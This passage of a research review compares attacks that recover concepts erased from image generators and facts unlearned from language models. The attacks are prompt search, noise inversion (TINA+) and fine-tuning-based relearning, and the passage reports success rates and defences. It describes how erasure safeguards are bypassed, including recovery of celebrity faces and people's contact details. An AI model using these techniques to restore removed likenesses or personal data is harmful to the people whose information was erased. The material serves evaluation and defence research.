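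In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover three erased celebrities: Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and the singer Adam Lambert. They had erased the celebrities with ESD and with STEREO, which searches for attack prompts during erasure and trains the model to resist them. An attempt counted as a success only if the GIPHY detector found a face and its top prediction was the right person. The first five attacks in the table search over wording, while TINA+ searches over the starting noise.

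| Attack | ESD: Swift | ESD: Musk | ESD: Lambert | STEREO: Swift | STEREO: Musk | STEREO: Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 2% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MMA | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 12% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| P4D | 98% | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 98% | 100% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TINA+ | 96% | 98% | 94% | 94% | 46% | 64% |

Access to the weights made a large difference with ESD. The three attacks that Xiang and colleagues class as black-box, meaning they don't use the erased model's weights, never had a success rate above 12%, while the two white-box attacks almost always succeeded. An outsider would therefore find it much harder to recover these faces from a hosted service than from a model whose weights anyone can download.

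With STEREO, all five wording attacks scored 0% for all three people. Either STEREO removed the faces from the model, or the faces are still there but text prompts can no longer produce them.

### Searching over text vectors

An attack called CCE learns a new word vector from pictures of the erased person instead of choosing among existing words. It needs the model's weights and several pictures. If it succeeds, that would show that the denoising network can still draw the face when given a suitable vector.

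This evidence is somewhat weaker than evidence from a successful wording attack. CCE relies on textual inversion, which researchers first developed to personalize ordinary generators with new subjects. The learned vector may therefore bring in some of the person's features from the pictures.

Neither Farashah and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues ran CCE on erased people. The closest result is an accidental one in *TINA*, an earlier paper by the second group (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). When they used CCE on models that had erased Van Gogh's painting style, it mostly produced portraits of Van Gogh. This shows that a learned vector can mix up a person with other things linked to the same name, and a classifier trained only on style or only on faces could miss the mix-up. It doesn't show that an erased person came back, because the erasure had targeted his style and not his face.

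### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* distinguishes between steering a model away from a concept (avoidance) and destroying its ability to draw it (destruction). This distinction offers a way to interpret STEREO's zeros.

After avoidance, at least some attacks should recover the concept, and the images that replace it should vary. After destruction, no kind of attack should recover it, and the replacement images should tend to be similar. Destruction should also damage other concepts more, because it changes what the model can draw and not only how it responds to a prompt.

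Lu and colleagues (not the Lu who wrote the MACE paper) looked for these traces with 10 objects and three art styles. UCE behaved like avoidance, because textual inversion recovered the erased concept in 71% of images. The model drew unrelated concepts correctly 75% of the time. Gradient ascent, which trains the denoising network to make the concept less likely, behaved more like destruction. Textual inversion recovered the concept in only 0.6% of images, but the model drew unrelated concepts correctly just 52% of the time.

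STEREO resisted textual inversion almost as well as gradient ascent did, with a 6% recovery rate, and damaged unrelated concepts about as much. But when the original model drew the first fifth of an image and the erased model finished it, the concept appeared in 21% of STEREO's images, compared with 3% for gradient ascent and 62% for UCE. Some of this recovery came from the original model's part of the drawing. However, every method received the same kind of help, and the concept still returned much more often with STEREO than with gradient ascent.

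Another of their tests uses the ordinary prompt without an input picture and adds extra noise during generation, which may divert the process from the course set by erasure. The researchers repeated this and kept the image that best matched the concept's name. The concept appeared in 22% of the images for UCE and 1% for STEREO. This test would be especially informative when the erased concept is a person, because a face that came back could not have come from a picture supplied by the tester.

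### Searching over starting noise

An image generator can run with no randomness beyond its starting noise, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. Inversion runs this process backward, from a picture to noise that would generate it. The tester needs the model's weights and a picture of the person.

TINA+ runs the inversion with an empty prompt, so the result doesn't depend on how the erased model responds to a name or description. Ordinary inversion approximates each backward step, and without a prompt the small errors add up. TINA+ corrects each step, and the erased model then generates an image from the resulting noise.

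Against STEREO, TINA+ recovered Swift in 94% of attempts, Musk in 46% and Lambert in 64%, although no wording attack had recovered any of them. If STEREO had destroyed the faces, TINA+'s noise search should have failed too. The results better fit avoidance, in which the erasure cuts the link from the name and other text to the face, but the denoising network can still form the face.

Each success reproduces a picture that the tester already had, so these results do not show that someone could use the erased model to put Swift in a new scene. Xiang and colleagues generated the pictures with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept 50 per person that the detector recognized. The model could therefore draw every target before the erasure, which probably made the targets easier to recover than new photographs would be.

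### Can a model rebuild a face it never learned?

The noise has as many numbers as the compressed picture, so a search might encode the picture in the noise. In that case, an erased model could rebuild any face, including one it had never seen, and a successful rebuild would not be evidence that the model still retained information about the person.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) raised this concern in tests that covered nine erasure methods and six concepts, none of them a person. The paper uses "memory" for anything a model can generate, whether the model learned it from training pictures or can produce it through general skill. By that definition, a model that rebuilt a face it had never seen would count as remembering it.

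To make success harder, they required the recovered noise to be likely, meaning similar to the random noise from which a generator normally starts. They compared pictures of the erased concept with ordinary photographs:

relative distance = distance of erased pictures' noise from random noise / distance of ordinary photographs' noise from random noise

The distances compare how likely the two sets of noise are. A value near 1 means the erased concept is about as easy to reach as anything else, and a high value suggests the model has forgotten it. Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate successful forgetting with a value of about 43. The highest value in their main experiment was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many erased models scored about the same as the original model.

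Comparisons with the original model and with ordinary photographs show that erasure made little difference to inversion, but they don't show what happens with something a model never learned. For that case, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* uses a picture of a church cut into small patches and shuffled. A model that had erased churches rebuilt it poorly, scoring 15 decibels, where the researchers treat 25 or more as high quality. The paper also includes a very unlikely image, which a model rebuilt with a score of just under 20. Inversion therefore can't reproduce everything equally well.

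This only partly answers the objection, because a shuffled church looks like nothing in ordinary photographs, whereas an unfamiliar person has eyes, a nose and a mouth in the usual places. The likelihood score also failed to identify the shuffled picture as unusual. Lower scores mean more likely, and the shuffled picture's noise scored 23,890, while ordinary photographs averaged about 24,900 in another of the erased models.

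Rusanovsky and colleagues also found at least ten clearly different noises for each picture in a smaller sample, starting each search from an unrelated photograph. They conclude that erasing a concept completely may be intractable. One would expect the same result if the space of possible noises were large enough to encode almost any picture.

The original TINA tested no people and had no control model that lacked the target concept. It still calls a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. *TINA+*, by the same group, added that control and found that the claim was wrong. It applied several kinds of inversion to an untrained denoising network with random weights. The table shows how often the detector recognized Taylor Swift in the 50 resulting images.

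| Inversion method | Swift recognized, untrained network |
|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 86% |
| TINA | 88% |
| TINA with a noisier starting point | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% |

The attack thus "recovered" Swift from an untrained network in 88% of attempts. For Van Gogh's style, TINA scored 60% on the untrained network but only 44% on a model that had erased the style with STEREO. An attack success rate from inversion is nearly meaningless without an untrained network as a control.

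A toy network that always predicts zero noise shows how this can happen. Inversion then only scales down the numbers in the compressed picture, and generation scales them back up. If inversion multiplies every number by 0.1, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.08, and generation turns it back into 0.8. This would recover any picture exactly, because the supposed noise is just a faint copy of it.

Xiang and colleagues detect such cases from the energy of the intermediate results, which is the sum of their squared numbers. Real noise has high energy, so the energy should rise as a picture becomes noisier:

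expected energy = a · (energy of the compressed picture) + (1 − a) · 16,384

Here a is the share of the picture left in the mixture, from 1 for the clean picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. If the picture's energy is 10,000 and a is 0.01, the expected energy is 100 + 16,220 = 16,320. The faint copy in the toy example would have an energy of only 100. On the untrained network, the energy fell when it should have risen. TINA+ penalizes paths whose energy drops far below the expected value. With this penalty, the untrained network no longer produced a recognizable picture of Swift.

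The control rules out the possibility that TINA+ can produce Swift's face from any network, whatever it has learned, since the same attack scored 0% on the untrained network and 94% on the model from which STEREO had erased her. But Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty to stop the attack from succeeding on an untrained network, and they ran the control for only one person. The untrained network also can't draw any face, so it is a poor substitute for a generator that has learned many other faces but never Swift's. Arc2Face can draw people who were not in its training data, so a general ability to draw faces might be enough to reconstruct Swift's too.

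An easy test would be to run TINA+ on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 with photographs of people who became prominent only after the model's training data were collected, such as the politicians in the fine-tuning experiment by Verma and colleagues. If TINA+ rebuilt their faces as often as Swift's, its success with Swift would be weak evidence of what the model had learned from her pictures. The GIPHY detector might not recognize these people, but researchers could measure face similarity instead.

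The results suggest that TINA+ can't rebuild just any face from any trained model. It recovered Musk in 98% of attempts after ESD but only 46% after STEREO, and Lambert in 94% after ESD but only 64% after STEREO. STEREO must therefore have changed something in the weights that the reconstruction needed. It could have removed some of the model's information about each man, or it could have damaged the model more generally, since Lu and colleagues found that STEREO made models considerably worse at unrelated concepts. Inverting pictures of people whom STEREO had not erased would help distinguish these explanations.

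It is fairly well established that text attacks can fail to recover a face the model can still generate. It is not yet known whether the model generates that face from what it learned about the person or from what it learned about faces in general.

### Fame and training frequency of the people attacked

These studies tried to recover only 13 erased people, ten in the TEA experiment and three in the TINA+ experiment. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, the original TINA and *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* did not try to recover any. All 13 are celebrities whom the GIPHY detector can name. The ten from TEA, Adam Driver to Anne Hathaway, come from the start of an alphabetical list, so they were not chosen to cover different levels of fame.

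None of these results show how training frequency affects recovery. Farashah and colleagues pooled their ten celebrities, so their rates can't be separated by person. Xiang and colleagues report a rate for each person but not the number of training images, and three people are too few to reveal a trend. After ESD, the rates were nearly the same for all three. After STEREO, Swift was much easier to recover than Musk, although both are extremely famous. Lambert, probably the least famous of the three, fell between them. The gap between Musk and Lambert could be due to chance, since each rate is based on 50 pictures.

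Like the 200-celebrity test, TINA+ selects its targets in a way that would exclude most people with few training images. A tester could use a real photograph instead, but the objection about unseen faces matters most in that case. Inversion might succeed even if the model had never learned a private person's face, and that success could look like failed erasure.

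## Recovering a person by further training, and how to tell relearning from learning

After a person has been erased from a model, anyone with a copy can train it further on pictures of that person and see whether the face returns. This attack, called relearning, is the hardest recovery attack to interpret. Searching over prompts or starting noise leaves the model's weights unchanged, but relearning changes them, and a few photographs can be enough to teach a generator a face that was absent from its original training data.

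Personalization methods such as DreamBooth let a user fine-tune an ordinary generator on a handful of photographs of someone and then place that person in new scenes. In the fine-tuning experiment by Verma and colleagues, 100 pictures of each newly prominent politician were enough to teach Stable Diffusion a partial likeness. So when an erased star's face comes back after further training, the new pictures may have supplied it.

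### The recovery gap

A never-trained reference can separate the two explanations. The tester trains the erased model and the reference on the same photographs for the same number of steps, then compares how much the face similarity rises in each:

recovery gap = (erased model after − erased model before) − (reference after − reference before)

The reference model can learn the face only from the new photographs, so its gain measures new learning. If the erased model gains clearly more, the erasure probably left some knowledge of the face behind.

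The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A tester trains each erased model until its similarity score reaches 0.32, which takes far more photographs for the private person than for the film star.

| Hypothetical test | Film star | Private person |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the original training data | 50,000 | 3 |
| Similarity before erasure | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Photographs used for relearning | 5 | 60 |
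| Training steps | 50 | 600 |
| Erased model, before and after relearning | 0.02 → 0.32 | 0.02 → 0.32 |
| Reference, before and after the same training | 0.02 → 0.08 | 0.02 → 0.31 |
| Recovery gap | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The raw recovery is 0.30 for both people. But training on the star's five photographs raised the reference by only 0.06, so most of the star's recovered likeness came from leftover knowledge. Training on the private person's 60 photographs raised the reference by 0.29, so nearly all of that person's likeness was newly learned.

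With enough training, both models will draw the face equally well, even if the erased model had a large head start. A tester should therefore measure the gap between them at several points during training.

A small gap can also arise if the erasure damaged the model's ability to draw faces in general. The model will then relearn every face slowly, which can hide leftover knowledge. Training both models on photographs of a stranger would reveal this damage.

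The main obstacle is the cost of the reference, about $600,000 for a model like Stable Diffusion. A cheaper comparison uses only one model. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) tested a model on facts it had learned and then lost during later training, and on matched facts it had never been given. The model relearned the lost facts faster than it learned the new ones. Earlier training on a wrong answer to the same question gave no advantage, so the faster relearning seems to have come from having learned the fact itself.

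A tester could likewise compare an erased person with several similar-looking strangers in the same generator. However, the paper studied forgetting through continued training, whereas deliberate unlearning might make one name unusually hard to retrain. A comparison with strangers would not reveal this.

### Comparing an unlearned generator with a retrained one

Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made this kind of comparison with image generators in *UNO*. They trained a small generator on about 200,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset and used four methods to make it forget male faces. They then trained each unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 pictures of men, and did the same with a model trained only on the pictures of women.

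They divided the increase in male faces in the unlearned model by the increase in the retrained one. A ratio of 1 means both learned equally fast. All four unlearned models had ratios between 1.33 and 1.53, which suggests they had kept some of what they had learned about male faces.

The evidence is limited because each ratio comes from a single run, with 128 generated images per measurement. A ratio also doesn't give the size of the gap. A ratio of 1.5 could come from increases of 60 and 40 percentage points, or from increases of 3 and 2, and with 128 images the smaller difference would be one or two images. The generator had only 8.7 million weights and produced images of 64 by 64 pixels. It also forgot a broad category, not a person.

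The same test gave the opposite result for handwritten digits. After Mandal and Gottwald made a model forget the digit 1, all the ratios were below 0.32. A model that had simply forgotten the digit should relearn it about as fast as the retrained model, so ratios this low suggest resistance to training, though Mandal and Gottwald take them as a sign that the unlearning worked. The ratio was 0 for gradient ascent, which had ruined the model's images.

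A single retrained model can also be a misleading standard, because retrained models differ from one another. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten of them to test image classifiers that had forgotten one of ten classes. They then trained every model further on five of the forgotten pictures and counted how many passes through the data each model needed to recognize 90% of new pictures from that class.

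| Model | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D recovered sooner than any of the retrained models, which is good evidence of leftover knowledge. If Yong and colleagues had retrained only one model for reference, it might have been one of the three that never recovered, and the difference would have looked even larger.

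SCRUB recovered fastest, but it got every other class wrong, so it had probably started giving the forgotten label to everything. A generator trained on a few photographs could similarly start drawing the same face for every name. Testers should therefore also check the model's pictures of other people.

### Training on pictures of other people

Training the erased model on pictures that don't show the erased person also avoids the ambiguity. Photographs of Henry Cavill, for example, contain almost no information about Andrew Garfield's face. If Garfield's face returns after training on them, it must have been in the weights already. A never-trained reference would gain almost nothing from the same pictures, so the raw recovery is close to the recovery gap.

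Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, ran this test with the 100 celebrities in the MACE benchmark's erasure group. After erasing all 100 from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on 250 generated images of ten other celebrities, including Cavill, Amy Winehouse and Jimmy Carter. The table shows how often the GIPHY detector recognized the erased people.

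| Method | After erasure | After fine-tuning on other people |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning almost completely undid ESD's erasure, bringing the detector's recognition of these celebrities close to the unedited model's rate of about 96%. EraseDiff's erasure had looked perfect before the fine-tuning. In a smaller test with ten people erased by MACE, 20 steps were enough to bring faces back. A user who fine-tunes a model only to improve its pictures of other celebrities could therefore restore the erased ones by accident.

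However, the fine-tuning data were somewhat related to the test. They showed other celebrities, and some prompts had the same form as the test prompts, such as "A portrait of" followed by a name. Fine-tuning may have repaired a general link between celebrity names and faces that the erasure had broken for many people at once.

A wording attack recovered celebrities erased with UCE in 76% of images, so UCE's result doesn't show that the model lost their faces. Fine-tuning on other people apparently doesn't repair the connection from the erased name to the face, but an attack that avoids that connection can still produce the face. Recovery after this kind of training is therefore strong evidence of leftover knowledge, while a lack of recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

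Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, using a simplified linear model. Their bound concerns the part of the fine-tuning gradient that lies in the erased directions, the ones the model needs to produce the erased concept:

size of that part ≥ 2 · √(1 − a) · √γ

Here, a is the share of the picture left after adding noise, and γ measures how much the fine-tuning directions overlap with the erased ones. For a single fine-tuning direction at 60° to the erased one, γ is cos² 60° = 0.25. With a = 0.19, the bound is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, so fine-tuning must push the model back toward the concept.

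They conclude that any overlap makes some recovery inevitable. Their formula doesn't establish this, because γ measures the overlap of only the least aligned direction. If the fine-tuning data also include one direction at a right angle to the erased concept, γ is 0 and the bound no longer guarantees any recovery. The experiments are much better evidence than the theory.

The study reports one average for all 100 people, so it can't show whether those with more training images were easier to recover. The original model also drew all 100 almost perfectly.

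*Concept Score Relearning* (2026) introduces a relearning attack that works on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer FLUX.1 Dev, whereas earlier attacks depended on the design of one model family.

### Training a language model on text without the answer

The same idea works with text. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained unlearned language models on related material that didn't contain the answers they later tested. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a model forget ten fictional authors, then retrained it on questions and answers that left out one book by each author.

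One of the authors had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". The unlearned model gave a wrong title for the second book. After retraining on questions that mentioned only the first, it gave the right title again, which it could hardly have guessed. This attack recovered more than 70% of the missing titles after brief unlearning, and fewer after longer unlearning.

Researchers disagree about which retraining text works best. Hu and colleagues found that related text recovered more than unrelated text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic. It also points out that some earlier comparisons used a fixed number of passes through datasets of different sizes, so the larger datasets produced more updates. The recovery gap therefore requires training both models for the same number of steps.

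Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that relearning speed alone has no reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many steps would show that a fact was hidden rather than removed. They instead unlearned a set of independent facts, such as the years of events, then retrained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the remaining 20%. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help a model guess the year of another, so a correct answer on the held-out facts suggests that they were still in the weights.

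They used three methods on Llama 3: gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal vectors for the forgotten text. Their measure was:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the model's original training, such as the years of major events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the knowledge had been suppressed rather than removed.

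The results differed for the birth years of invented people, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods. A model never trained on these birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Accuracy after the other two methods was therefore close to that of the never-trained model, as it would be if the birth years had been removed.

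Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easier to reverse than pretraining. If so, unlearning experiments that first fine-tune a model on invented people may make forgetting look easier than it is for real people. Frequency could also contribute, because major historical events appear in many documents, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

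### A reference model for personal data

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind LEGATO) report the closest match to the recovery gap for personal data. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on Enron emails and news articles, then made it unlearn people's contact details. They fine-tuned a reference model on the news articles alone. They asked each model directly for the details before and after training it on 50 examples for three passes.

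| Model | Details recovered by asking | After training on 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% |
| Reference | 0.02% | 13.1% |

The unlearned model gained 56.3 percentage points and the reference model gained 13.1, so the recovery gap is about 43 points. The subtraction is necessary because the reference model improved even though it had never been trained on the emails. Company email addresses often follow a pattern that a model can probably pick up from a few examples.

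The original model's score also rose, from 14.5% to 60.6%. It had learned many details that it didn't give when asked directly, so even before unlearning, a low score on direct questions was poor evidence that the model lacked the information.

The study's other methods are harder to compare because some received ten passes of training instead of three. RMU's recovery was only 18.3% even after ten passes, but the model's score on questions about the news had fallen from 27.4 to 8.4, so damage to the model may explain part of RMU's resistance.

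Chen and colleagues also tested birth dates and birthplaces of fictional authors. After relearning, the reference model got 2.1% of them right, a model unlearned with gradient ascent got 26.2%, and one unlearned with NPO got 38.1%. These details came from fine-tuning too, so fine-tuned facts are not always easy to remove.

### Defences against relearning

Newer methods try to make unlearning withstand further training. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace the weakness to the model's internal vectors. A few directions account for most of the variation among these vectors, and unlearning mainly changes the model along those directions. According to their approximate analysis, relearning also reverses those changes first:

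share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

Here σ² is the variation along a direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If c · T = 3, relearning reverses 95% of the change along a direction with σ² = 1, but only 3% along one with σ² = 0.01.

Their method, MCU, therefore removes the dominant directions from the vectors before calculating the unlearning loss. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table shows accuracy on the years of historical events in Deeb and Roger's 80/20 test. MLP Breaking is another unlearning method that changes internal vectors.

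| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 30.8% | 54.9% | 52.0% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

The combination almost stopped the recovery, and with MLP Breaking the model lost little general knowledge. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, since MCU on its own left RMU at 54.9%.

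These results don't yet show removal, because Xiao and colleagues did not compare their models with a never-trained reference, and a defence can also work by making the model harder to train. Deeb and Roger tested an earlier defence of that kind, RepNoise, and recovered the knowledge after trying many learning rates and training lengths. The MCU tests covered facts about events and hazardous subjects, not people.

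### Repetition and recovery

Of these relearning studies, only the one by Hu and colleagues varied how often something appeared in training, and only in a toy experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared one, three, five or seven times. They unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair, then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The table shows how often the model produced the pair again.

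| Times the pair appeared | After 7 steps | After 12 steps | After 17 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 23% |
| 5 | 2% | 17% | 97% |
| 7 | 8% | 48% | 100% |

The retraining text never included "Mark" after "Anthony", so it didn't teach the model the pair. Repetition made the recovery faster and more complete. This fits Krishnan and colleagues' finding that unlearning leaves more behind when a person's biography has appeared more often.

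But a pair of first names is much simpler to memorize than a person, and the experiment covers only one pair, with at most seven repetitions. It also lacks a reference model that was never trained on the pair, although the model trained on the pair once never recovered it and so gives a rough baseline.

Researchers could add a relearning test to an erasure experiment on the politicians used in Verma and colleagues' fine-tuning study. They would retrain each erased model on a few new photographs and measure the recovery gap at each image count. The reference would take little compute, since it needs only the same fine-tuning without the politicians' pictures. Fine-tuned knowledge may be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training, so the gaps could understate what erasure leaves behind for a real film star.
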